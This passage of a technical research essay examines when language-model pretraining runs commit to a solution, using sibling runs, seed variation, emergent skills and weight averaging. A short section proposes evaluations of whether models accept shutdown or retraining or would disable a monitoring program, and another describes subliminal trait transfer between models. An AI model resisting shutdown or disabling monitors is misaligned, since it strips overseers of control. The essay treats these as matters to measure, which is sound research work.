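CKA is useful for transformers because rotating the residual stream doesn't affect it. However, it gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, so a small feature that determines whether a model refuses a request may barely change the result. Kwok and colleagues also point out that similar representations don't guarantee a shared basin. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) says that representational measures and output measures each give only a partial view. Comparisons of sibling runs should start with outputs. CKA can then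 help locate the layers where two siblings with different outputs begin to diverge.

A further test is to put both siblings through identical post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and compare their answers afterwards. Let $A_s(\theta)$ be the assistant that results from weights $\theta$ with training seed $s$, and let $D$ be any of the measures above, written so that larger values mean larger differences. The part of the difference that comes from pretraining is roughly

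$$\Delta=\overline{D\big(A_s(\theta_1),A_{s'}(\theta_2)\big)}-\overline{D\big(A_s(\theta_i),A_{s'}(\theta_i)\big)},\qquad s\neq s'.$$

The first average compares assistants made from different siblings. The second compares assistants made from the same sibling, so it measures the noise from post-training alone.

This test is the closest to how people use language models, and it can reveal differences that don't show before post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* describes models that matched in refusals and capability, then diverged under identical further training. But heavy post-training could hide a difference that lighter post-training would leave visible. Comparing the siblings after a short and a long round would show whether this happens. The test is also the most laborious one here, because every sibling needs at least two post-training runs.

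### The noise floor

Even two checkpoints from the end of the same run give slightly different answers. A benchmark can't show a real difference between siblings unless the difference is larger than this noise. *Signal and Noise* defines a benchmark's noise as $s/\bar m$, where $s$ and $\bar m$ are the standard deviation and mean of the scores of a run's last few checkpoints. For 1-billion-parameter models, scores on the harder part of ARC spanned 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints, so a one-point difference between two siblings on that test could be noise.

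This low-compute estimate tracks the noise between runs with different initializations or data orders. It tracked the variation between checkpoints over a whole run even more closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 across benchmarks. A study still needs some independent runs to measure how large the noise between runs is, because different kinds of noise can be highly correlated without being equally large. In the paper, five checkpoints were enough for a rough estimate on almost every benchmark, but most benchmarks needed about twenty for an estimate within 20% of the value from 30 checkpoints.

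To estimate the floor for a divergence, one can average the divergence between pairs of nearby checkpoints from late in one run. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated KL divergence for Pythia models from the probabilities they assign to 10,000 passages, and expressed it in bits per byte of text. Late in training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by about 0.01 to 0.05. Finished 410-million-parameter models with different seeds differed by about 0.1. At worst, then, the floor takes up about half the range in which a sibling's result could fall.

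The spacing of the checkpoints has little effect on the floor. In a late stretch of the Pythia runs, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the KL divergence grew only as the number of steps to the power of 0.15 to 0.33, depending on model size. A gap of 10,000 steps therefore gives a floor only 1.4 to 2.1 times as high as a gap of 1,000 does. Part of this growth may be real learning, which would make the floor too high, so short gaps are safer.

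The floor also has to come from models in the same condition as the siblings. If the siblings finish with annealing, the researcher should anneal the nearby checkpoints in the same way. Siblings should also be compared at the same numerical precision. Kishino and colleagues found that storing the weights of 50 popular models in 8 bits changed their outputs by a median of 0.44 bits per byte, more than four times the difference between Pythia seeds. Comparing one sibling at full precision with another in 8 bits could easily hide the effect of data order.

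### A normalized divergence score

A raw divergence is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. Independent runs with the same settings provide a natural ceiling, since they share neither a starting point nor a data order. For siblings that branched at step $k$, a normalized score is

$$S(k)=\frac{D_{\text{siblings}}(k)-D_{\text{floor}}}{D_{\text{seeds}}-D_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average JS divergence is 0.020 nats between siblings, 0.012 between nearby checkpoints and 0.045 between independent seeds. Then

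$$S=\frac{0.020-0.012}{0.045-0.012}=\frac{0.008}{0.033}\approx 24\%.$$

The siblings show about a quarter of the possible divergence. Without subtracting the floor, the figure would be 44%. Subtraction makes sense because, for similar distributions, KL and JS both grow with the square of the differences in log-probability, and the squares of independent differences add up on average. The score is still sensitive to errors in the floor. It would be 29% if the true floor were 0.010 nats and 19% if it were 0.014 nats.

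Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reported the difference between siblings as a share of the difference between unrelated runs, which is the same score without a floor. Their 170-million-parameter siblings that branched at 62.5% of training differed 38% as much as unrelated runs did. If the floor were a tenth of the difference between unrelated runs, the score would be 31%. This correction would not change their finding of a gradual decline.

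The score can be plotted against the branch point, with the share of training completed on a logarithmic horizontal axis. If the siblings in the example branched at 10% of training, others that branched at 1% differ by 0.038 nats, and those that branched at 40% differ by 0.014, the curve starts near 100% at the left edge and falls to 79% at 1% of training, 24% at 10% and 6% at 40%. A second curve on the same plot can show the barrier between siblings as a share of the barrier between independent seeds. If that curve has already reached zero at 1% of training, the order of later data no longer determines which basin a run ends in but still has a large effect on the outputs. A study that measured only the barrier would date commitment to 1% of training, when most of the possible difference in behaviour could still develop.

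Each measure needs its own floor, ceiling and curve. Siblings could score 5% on next-token probabilities and 60% on which harmful requests they refuse.

### Which behaviours matter for alignment?

For questions about alignment, average next-token divergence is mainly a secondary check, because most tokens in ordinary text have nothing to do with whether a model is honest or safe. Tests of honesty and safety work best after the sibling runs have had identical post-training, because pretrained models tend to continue a text rather than respond as an assistant.

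For refusals, the test set should contain both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful half. Siblings should be compared request by request, because two that each refuse 95% of harmful requests can fail on different ones, in which case fixing the failures found in one would not fix the other's.

Testing honesty requires separating answers the model knows are false from mistakes it makes out of ignorance. Researchers can ask a factual question neutrally, then ask it again after a user has insisted on a wrong answer. They keep only the questions the model answers correctly the first time and count how often it switches to the wrong answer. Siblings with the same factual accuracy could have very different switching rates.

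Stated aims are the least reliable of the three, because what a model says about its aims may not predict what it does. A researcher can ask each sibling run whether it would accept being shut down or retrained, offer fixed answers in several wordings and orders, and compare the probabilities the runs assign to each answer. The test should also include tasks in which the model could act on such an aim, such as a simulated computer job in which it could switch off a monitoring program.

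The most worrying behaviours are often rare, so measuring them takes many samples. If a model produces a certain response once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Comparing two siblings takes even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 23,500 responses from each sibling. For rates of 10% and 20%, about 200 from each are enough. The responses should also come from many prompts, because thousands of samples from one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt.

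Researchers can replace some of this sampling by computing the probability that each sibling assigns to a rare response. *Signal and Noise* found a large gain from a similar change on ordinary benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, measuring the probability of the correct solution instead of the share of problems solved raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8. Scoring probabilities works less well for open-ended behaviour, because a harmful answer can take countless forms and researchers can score only a few of them.

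The more behaviours a researcher tests, the more differences will appear by chance. With 40 separate tests at the 5% level, two siblings that behave identically will still appear to differ on about two of them. The researcher should choose the main behaviours before training the siblings, and retest any surprising result on new prompts.

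## What do pretraining runs with different random seeds show?

The differences between runs with different random seeds, used above as the ceiling for siblings, also set a rough upper limit on what commitment could determine. If ten runs of a model finished with the same answers, it would hardly matter when each committed. But the finished models don't show when the runs diverged. Two runs could end with the same differences whether they diverged permanently at step 500 or could still have changed solutions until step 100,000.

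Following the runs over time doesn't solve this, because two models can make nearly identical predictions at step 256 although their weights already lead them towards different solutions. They can also disagree at step 2,000 in ways that later training will remove.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

PolyPythias is the largest public set of pretraining runs with different random seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues tested its models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks throughout training. They compared each run's answers with those of one reference run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the science questions in ARC Easy and SciQ, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If answers are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of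 0.7 means that two runs choose the same option on about 78% of questions, and 0.5 means about 63%.

They also compared each checkpoint's answers with the final answers of its own run. Agreement rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000, and then climbed until the end of training. At step 10,000, which is 7% of the run, a model's answers therefore matched its own final answers about as well as another seed's final answers did. This doesn't rule out early commitment, because a weak early model can't match a better later one very closely, even if it has already committed to a solution.

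A fairer test would compare run A's answers at step 10,000 with the final answers of both A and B. If A's early answers were closer to A's final answers than to B's, some trait particular to A would have lasted through the remaining 93% of training. The checkpoints are public, so the test needs no new training. Even a clear result would not show commitment, because a different order of later data might have removed the trait.

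The early peak in agreement probably comes from simple answers that every seed learns first. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the models begin by choosing the same incorrect baseline answer. For instance, a model that has learned only how common words are might answer "water" instead of "carbon dioxide" when asked which gas plants take from the air, and so would every other seed trained on the same text. The gender tests are consistent with this explanation, since the models shifted suddenly towards words for men between steps 100 and 1,000, in prompts where either gender would fit.

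*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* supports this explanation with next-token probabilities from five of the ten seeds. Until about step 16, the models give every token nearly the same probability. From step 16 to 256, their predictions converge sharply as each model learns the overall frequencies of tokens while mostly ignoring context. From step 256 to 2,000, they diverge just as sharply because the models begin to use context in different ways. Only after that do the larger models start to slowly reconverge.

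The models' probabilities are most alike several hundred steps before their multiple-choice answers are. Choosing among four options is a coarser comparison, so models may keep picking the same option for a while after their probabilities have diverged. The agreement occurs when the models have learned little that could distinguish them, so it isn't evidence of a shared basin. The learning rate warms up over the first 1,430 steps, which may also affect the timing of these phases.

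### Two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among the fifty PolyPythias runs, the 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes (seeds 3 and 4). Both finished with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Kishino and colleagues identified the same two runs from predictions alone, because the runs' KL divergence from the other seeds was much larger than usual.

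Ten runs form 45 pairs, 17 of which include seed 3 or 4. Keeping those 17 pairs would raise the ceiling and make siblings look more committed than they are.

The two outlier runs had begun to behave unusually long before their accuracy fell. Van der Wal and colleagues reduced each checkpoint to statistics such as the average size and spread of its weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs pass through the states in order. The outliers entered the third state too soon, skipped the fourth, and later fell back to the first. The method would give a poor early warning, however, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably. It is also unclear whether the runs were bound to fail once they departed from the normal sequence of states. Restarting them from checkpoints saved before the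 spikes, with the data in a different order, could show whether that avoids the spikes.

The normal runs change state at similar times. With 160 million parameters, the changes come near steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and the standard deviation between seeds is never more than 1,600 steps. This does not show that the runs commit to one solution, because two models can have weights of the same average size and spread and still compute different functions. All the runs also follow the same learning-rate schedule, which probably accounts for some of the shared timing.

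### Skills that only some seeds learn

A kappa of 0.5 could come from many small disagreements, or from a few skills that one run has and the other lacks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found differences of the second kind in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). In their main experiments, they trained models with 80 to 250 seeds per setting and looked at the whole distribution of scores instead of the average. On several tasks the distribution was bimodal, with one group of runs succeeding, another failing, and few in between.

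| Task | Seeds per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, trained on lengths up to 35 and tested at 40 | 200 | Two groups appear once the model has three layers, or two attention heads per layer |
| Counting, trained on lengths up to 30 and tested at 60 | 250 | With two layers, about a quarter of runs fail |
| MMLU, a set of exam questions, making up 10% of the training data | 80 | One group scores near 0%, the other 25% or more |
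| Turning statements into questions, with 10% of the copied statements favouring the correct rule | 80 | One group scores near 0%, the other 80% to 100% |

The question task gives the clearest example of runs learning different rules. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English speakers move "will", the main auxiliary verb, to the front. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary, "can". Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on a diagnostic set where the correct rule scores about 100% and the other about 0%. Larger models did not always learn the correct rule. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while six-layer models split into a large group at 100% and a small one at 0%.

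Zhao and colleagues started the 80 runs in their MMLU experiment from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion parameters, rather than pretraining each model from scratch. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained it further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near zero because they never learned to give an answer in the required form. With more than 20%, all runs scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split at 10% is therefore mainly between runs that learned the answer format and runs that didn't. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format in every run on the same mix.

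Scoring answers as right or wrong can make a smooth change look like a sharp jump. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss on the MMLU questions, and the runs still fell into separate groups. The distribution of training loss across runs had a single smooth peak. So two runs with nearly the same loss on ordinary text can differ in whether they have a skill.

This is easy to miss with a small sample of runs. If a quarter of runs fail, two runs chosen at random will both succeed or both fail 63% of the time.

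The MMLU runs all start from the same pretrained model, so they somewhat resemble runs branched from a shared checkpoint. They show that long shared pretraining doesn't guarantee the same result after part of the network has been reset. But randomizing two layers disturbs the model far more than reordering text does, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training noise would make the runs diverge in the same way.

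### When do the jumps happen?

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the ten-seed Pythia checkpoints to find when a skill appears. One prompt listed the digits from 1 to 9, then repeated them up to 8. They counted the skill as learned at the first checkpoint where "9" was the model's most likely next token, and confirmed that models did not lose it later.

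All ten seeds learned to continue this sequence at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the training step at which they did so varied widely between seeds of the same size. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually about two billion tokens apart.

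The leap coincided with a change in attention. Each attention head assigns every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards they concentrated it on a few useful positions, which is what "sparse" means here. One head had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to find the matching place in the first copy of the sequence.

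To test whether these patterns caused the leap, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the checkpoint just after it and recorded where each head attended. They then imposed those patterns on the checkpoint just before the leap, leaving its weights unchanged. They did this one head at a time to find the 16 with the largest effect, then with those 16 together, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint could already use the information and mainly lacked the ability to find it.

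The timing depends on the skill. Even small models learned quite early to repeat a word from earlier in the prompt. The ability to work out which of two people receives something was often still missing from most seeds at around 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Baherwani and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter models with Pythia's settings on a different body of text, and none of them could copy a sequence by step 5,000. Even for one skill, a single run can improve suddenly at different steps for different prompts. Only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter seeds could copy every sequence in a larger test.

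This seems to conflict with van der Wal and colleagues' argument that core functions emerge at a consistent stage whatever the seed. They cite studies that found several kinds of attention head forming in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Both could be right if the general machinery forms on the same schedule in every run, but runs differ in how early the model learns when to apply it. Baherwani and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why prompts differ. Their evidence covers only simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it may not describe how a large model acquires, say, a tendency to deceive.

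Training runs can learn things in different orders and still reach the same solution. Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on a synthetic task with 16 output bits, each computed from its own set of three input bits. Runs with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times, although the task has only one correct set of connections. Similarly, two language models that learn to copy at steps 8,000 and 30,000 might end up copying in the same way.

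### Initialization or data order?

Runs that share their initial weights but see the data in different orders branch at step 0, so they can show whether a language model is committed to its final solution before training begins, as LeNet was in the image experiments.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 with initialization alone and 0.0072 with data order alone. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give about 0.0105. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by roughly a third, so these figures don't establish which source matters more. The results from averaging several models' predictions are more informative,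 because averaging improves predictions only if the models differ. Varying either source alone gave most of the improvement, with data order helping slightly more.

Data order and initialization also had about equal effects in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), which crossed three orders with five initializations. Both changed how the models handled unfamiliar examples without affecting accuracy on examples like those in training.

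Data order affected the text that models write more than initialization did. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained groups of three one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, then trained a classifier to tell which of the three had written a passage. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. A classifier given only word counts was right 44.5% of the time when the models differed in both initialization and data order, and about as often when they differed only in data order. When they differed only in initialization, it was right 38.0% of the time. Suzuki and colleagues infer that initialization does not affect word frequencies, but 38.0% is clearly above chance, so a weaker effect seems more likely than none.

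*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (August 2026) seemed to support the same conclusion. It measured how far each training example moved a model towards the final weights of its run. In 160-million-parameter runs labelled as differing only in initialization, the kinds of text with the most and least influence changed over training in almost the same way from run to run. Runs with different data orders varied somewhat more, so the paper suggested that data order may matter more than initialization.

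That comparison no longer holds. In October, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released models labelled as having different initializations did not use different initialization seeds. If they also shared their data order, as intended, they are repeats of one run, which would explain why they matched so well. They might then be useful as a control, since any differences between them would come from hardware rounding alone, starting at step 0. A researcher should compare their weights at step 0 before using them either to study the effect of initialization or as a control.

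Tang and colleagues trained two replacements for the original model with different initializations, and a fresh copy of the original for comparison. They then studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. For 160-million-parameter Pythia models, the results depended strongly on what the teacher and student shared.

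| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain in those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

By this measure, sharing an initialization matters much more than sharing a data order, so some trace of the initial weights must survive a full run on reordered text. Yet the drop from the first row to the second is also large, so the initial weights leave much of the outcome undetermined. The trace may be specific to these models. In one-billion-parameter OLMo models, 37% of students succeeded whether or not they shared the teacher's initialization, as long as their training text differed from the teacher's. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead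 of its numbers, same-model pairs also had no consistent advantage.

Neither initialization nor data order matters more by every measure. Data order alone produces much of the variety seen between independent runs, which is good evidence that language models are not committed to a final solution at initialization. An experiment that reshuffles only the text can therefore detect most of the differences that matter.

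### Before and after a jump

Given the jumps, sibling runs should all have a skill if they branch after the trunk has learned it. If they branch earlier, they may differ, unless the trunk's weights have already determined whether the skill will appear.

Suppose a share $p$ of all runs learn the skill by the end of training. Two independent runs then disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. For a given trunk, let $p_t$ be the probability that a sibling branched from it learns the skill. Averaged over trunks, two siblings disagree with probability

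$$2\big[p(1-p)-\mathrm{Var}(p_t)\big].$$

If the state of the trunk makes no difference, the variance of $p_t$ is zero and siblings disagree as often as unrelated runs. If every trunk has already determined the outcome, $p_t$ is always 0 or 1, its variance equals $p(1-p)$, and siblings never disagree. For a skill that 70% of runs learn, independent runs disagree 42% of the time. If siblings branched at step 4,000 disagree 21% of the time, half of the variance in outcomes was fixed by that step.

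Independent runs can't reveal this split, however many there are, because each provides only one outcome from its own trunk, and the variance of those outcomes is $p(1-p)$ whether chance determined them at the start or near the end. The attention test doesn't reveal it either. It shows that a model could use a pattern shortly before learning it, but another data order might have delayed or prevented the pattern.

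Sibling runs that branch well before a jump are therefore the most informative. Some jumps come late. Tang and colleagues found that the transfer of preferences through numbers stayed weak for much of pretraining, then rose sharply at a step that varied between models. The original Pythia-160M still showed weak transfer as a student at step 85,000, 59% of the way through its run.

A first test could use the digit-copying skill in Pythia models with 70 million parameters or fewer, because some seeds at the smaller sizes never learn it. A complete run at 70 million parameters takes at most about 90 H100-hours at 40% utilization, so a university group could train several siblings from each of the ten trunks.

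## What does averaging models trained in parallel show?

When the links between machines are slow, engineers sometimes reduce communication by training several copies of a model separately and averaging their weights from time to time. Averaging also incidentally tests whether the copies, called replicas, are still in the same basin. If they have moved into different basins, the averaged model should perform poorly and training should suffer.

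For $N$ replicas with weights $\theta_i$ and average $\bar\theta$, the quantity to look at is

$$G=L(\bar\theta)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta_i).$$

With two replicas, $G$ is the excess loss at the midpoint, as in the barrier formula. If all the replicas lie in one smooth bowl with curvature matrix $A$, then

$$G\approx-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^\top A\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta),$$

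which is negative, so the average is better than a typical replica. A barrier between them makes $G$ positive. Papers on parallel training mostly judge their methods by the loss of the finished model, which is a much blunter measure than $G$. Replicas go on training after each average, so they can repair some of the damage that a bad one does.

### Training apart, then averaging

The simplest method is local SGD, named after stochastic gradient descent. Lin, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD*, describe it roughly as follows:

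1. Give every worker (a machine or group of machines) the same weights.
2. Let each worker take $H$ training steps on its own batches, with no contact between workers.
3. Replace every worker's weights with the average over all workers.
4. Repeat until the end of training.

With $H=1$, this is ordinary data-parallel training, where the workers combine their gradients at every step. If $H$ covers the whole run, the workers are sibling runs that average their weights only once, at the end. $H$ therefore sets how long the replicas can move apart between averages.

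DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, adapts local SGD to language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, use one optimizer inside each worker and another for the shared weights $\theta$:

1. Each worker copies $\theta$.
2. It takes $H$ inner steps, usually 500, with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Each worker keeps its own optimizer averages from round to round.
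3. Each worker reports how far it moved, $\Delta_i=\theta-\theta_i$, and the algorithm averages these into $\Delta$.
4. An outer optimizer with Nesterov momentum updates the shared weights: $v\leftarrow\mu v+\Delta$, then $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta(\Delta+\mu v)$.

Setting $\eta=1$ and $\mu=0$ would give a plain average, but Douillard and colleagues use $\eta=0.7$ and $\mu=0.9$. In the first round, the shared weights move $0.7\times1.9=1.33$ times the replicas' average displacement. If the replicas keep moving in the same direction, the factor climbs towards 7. The new shared weights therefore need not be the average of the replicas, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLoCo*. The loss of the shared model is not $L(\bar\theta)$, so good results from DiLoCo are only indirect evidence about $G$.

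### Why image training waited before averaging

Lin and colleagues found that image classifiers did better if the workers stayed synchronized at first. In their post-local SGD, the workers combine gradients at every step until the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training, and then train separately. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and $H=8$, test accuracy was 92.0% when the workers trained separately from the start and 92.9% when they waited, compared with 92.5% for ordinary training. With four workers, waiting made almost no difference (92.7% against 92.5%, with $H=16$).

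The timing of the switch mattered too. In one test, Lin and colleagues lengthened the initial phase to 50 of the 300 epochs, by which time the ordinary training curve had stabilized, but the noise from separate training still degraded the model soon afterwards. They suggest switching when a run enters the basin of a minimum. Douillard and colleagues describe a similar finding by Ortiz and colleagues (2021), who saw accuracy on ImageNet fall if the workers skipped the synchronized phase.

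This result probably owes more to the cut in the learning rate than to replicas leaving a shared basin because they separated too early. With 16 workers, the run lasts about 7,300 steps, so replicas that average every 16 steps are apart for 0.2% of it at a time. In the original instability analysis, copies of the same network, ResNet-20, ended in the same basin if they split after 3% of training. If that holds roughly for this recipe, epoch 50 is well past the commitment point, and replicas could hardly leave the basin in a few steps. Lin and colleagues offer a better explanation in their discussion of noise. Each worker uses a small batch, which makes its steps noisier, and noise does more harm while the learning rate is high.

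### Language models averaged from the start

Douillard and colleagues also began with a synchronized phase by default, training a 150-million-parameter model normally for 24,000 steps before switching to eight replicas for the remaining 64,000. They also tried switching after 12,000 or 48,000 steps, or starting the replicas from random weights. Starting from random weights raised perplexity by only about 0.1, which is less than 0.01 nats at a perplexity of about 15. This contradicts the pattern in the image results.

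The comparison slightly favors the random start, because its eight replicas train for the whole run and process about 31% more text. The first few averages also have little effect on the final perplexity. If each of the first ten had been bad enough to send training back to the beginning, the run would have wasted 5,000 of its 88,000 steps, and the finished model would be only a little worse. The result is good evidence that averaging worked for most of the run, but it doesn't show whether the replicas shared a basin in the first rounds, the period that matters most for early commitment.

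Averaging less often did little harm. Raising the interval $H$ from 50 to 1,000 steps increased perplexity by 2.9%, or 0.029 nats. But these runs began with the default 24,000 steps of ordinary training, so the replicas did not separate until 27% of the way through. The sweep does not test whether the same intervals would work as well if the replicas separated earlier.

Another test let some replicas train apart for much longer. Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped half of the updates that workers sent to be averaged, and a worker whose update was dropped continued from its own weights. Perplexity spiked at times during training but ended only 2.1% higher than without the dropped updates, even though each worker trained on different kinds of text. With eight workers and 128 rounds, a worker would be expected to miss eight averages in a row about twice, each time training alone for 4,500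 steps, or 5% of the run. However, this test also probably began from the pretrained model, and a replica that had diverged from the others would make up only part of an average.

Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, all from random weights. Their experiments also show that outer momentum makes the results harder to interpret, because it can raise or lower a model's quality for reasons unrelated to basins. Adding the outer optimizer lowered the loss at every model size even with a single replica, where there is nothing to average. Of the averaging intervals they tried, $H=1$ gave the worst loss, even though it leaves the replicas no time to separate.

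Comparing several replicas with one replica that uses the same outer optimizer gives a fairer estimate of how much averaging raises the loss. Charles and colleagues found that going from one replica to four raised the loss by 0.072 nats at 35 million parameters, 0.015 at 2.4 billion and 0.010 at 10 billion. The increase shrinks as models grow even after this correction, but averaging every 30 steps is still a weak test of whether replicas separate.

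In a harder test, with longer intervals between averaging, He and colleagues trained a 215-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps with eight workers. DiLoCo with $H=500$ ended with a validation loss of 2.802, compared with 2.723 for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Two methods that average the weights directly, without outer momentum, ended at 2.869 and 2.879. The second averaged only 41 times, so its replicas trained alone for about 1,200 steps at a time, or 2.4% of the run. Its loss was 0.16 nats higher than with ordinary training, which is substantial, but barriers like the roughly 5 nats that Speck and Shepard found between models with different seeds would have ruined the run.

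### More workers and longer intervals

Quality falls as the number of workers or the interval grows. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) measured this with up to 128 workers, training 178-million-parameter models on 20 tokens per parameter with $H=30$. Ordinary training reached a validation loss of 2.881.

| Workers | Outer step without momentum | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
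|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.887 | 2.869 | 2.842 |
| 2 | 2.905 | 2.882 | 2.852 |
| 8 | 2.990 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.178 | 3.077 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.601 | 3.355 | 3.160 |

IsoLoCo, Horoi and colleagues' improvement on DiLoCo, splits the average movement $\Delta$ for each weight matrix into singular directions, replaces all their strengths with the mean strength, and passes the result to the outer optimizer. This prevents a few dominant directions from controlling the update. Lowering only the strengths above the mean gave nearly the full benefit (2.894 with eight workers, against 2.889 for IsoLoCo).

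The first column of results, which is the closest to plain averaging, worsens by 0.71 nats between one worker and 128. Part of this comes from smaller batches, which make each replica's training much noisier, rather than from replicas leaving the basin. Horoi and colleagues split a fixed total batch among the workers, so a single worker had 524,000 tokens per step while each of 128 workers had about 4,100, or two passages of text.

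The 2023 results suggest that small batches cause much of the harm. Douillard and colleagues gave every replica a full batch regardless of the number of replicas, and perplexity improved from 16.23 with one replica to 15.02 with eight and 14.96 with 64. Some of that improvement comes from the extra text that additional replicas train on. Still, if barriers had formed between the 64 replicas during the 500 steps between averages, averaging them would not have produced a better model.

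IsoLoCo gives another reason for doubt. Going from one worker to 128 raises the loss by 0.486 nats with DiLoCo and by 0.318 with IsoLoCo, so rescaling the averaged movement removes about a third of the increase. IsoLoCo receives the same kind of average as DiLoCo and uses no information about where the individual replicas ended up, so at least part of the damage seems to come from how the outer step uses the average.

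Longer intervals between averages raised the loss less than extra workers did. With eight workers, raising $H$ from 30 to 240 increased DiLoCo's loss from 2.950 to 3.008. The run lasts about 6,800 steps, so at $H=240$ the replicas train separately for 3.5% of it between averages, a larger share than at $H=500$ in the 2023 experiments. The longer interval raised IsoLoCo's loss more than DiLoCo's (by 0.102 nats against 0.058), though IsoLoCo's loss remained slightly lower. If the replicas had begun to separate into different basins at these intervals, the loss would probably have risen sharply, but it didn't with either method.

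### How far do replicas drift?

The distance between replicas is easier to record than the loss between them, and several groups have done so. He and colleagues log two numbers at each average: the mean squared movement of the replicas, $D=\frac1N\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2$, and their coherence, $C=N\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/D$. Together these give the mean squared distance of the replicas from their average,

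$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2=D\left(1-\frac{C}{N}\right).$$

Coherence is about 1 if the replicas move in unrelated directions and $N$ if all $N$ move identically. With eight replicas and a coherence of 2, three quarters of the squared movement comes from differences between the replicas.

Douillard and colleagues compared the directions of movement and found something they did not expect. The directions were more alike when the replicas spent longer apart. A simple model explains why. Suppose each step adds the same drift $d$ for every replica, plus independent noise with total variance $\sigma^2$. After $H$ steps, the expected cosine similarity between two movements is about

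$$\frac{H\lVert d\rVert^2}{H\lVert d\rVert^2+\sigma^2},$$

which rises with $H$ because the noise partly cancels. Meanwhile, the squared distance between the replicas is $2H\sigma^2$, so it rises too. Two replicas can therefore move in increasingly similar directions while they get farther apart, and neither number determines whether there is a barrier between them.

When the workers trained on different kinds of text, their movements became more varied towards the end of the run. Douillard and colleagues suggest that each worker's model was falling into "a different nearby loss basin". That is unlikely in the sense of "basin" used here, because averaging the models kept working and the final perplexity was as good as with randomly divided text.

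In *NoLoCo*, Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025) studied replicas that never become identical again after training begins. Every 50 steps, random pairs of replicas exchange weights and move partly towards each other, with no averaging over the whole group. The spread of the weights across replicas grew until near the end of warm-up, then shrank as the learning rate fell. Its correlation with the learning rate was between 0.91 and 0.97.

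We would see this if all the replicas were jittering within a single basin. Kolehmainen and colleagues prove that the spread is proportional to the learning rate in a quadratic loss, but a quadratic loss has only one basin, so the proof assumes that the replicas share a basin, which is the question here. The pairwise exchanges would also pull replicas together regardless of the loss between them. The spread is scaled to the largest value in each run, so it can't be compared with the distance between unrelated models.

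Some of the *NoLoCo* runs split each replica into groups of layers on different machines, and a batch could pass through the early layers of one replica and the later layers of another. This works only if the replicas represent text in compatible ways. However, the mixing also trains them to stay compatible, so these runs provide little evidence about how similar replicas would be without it.

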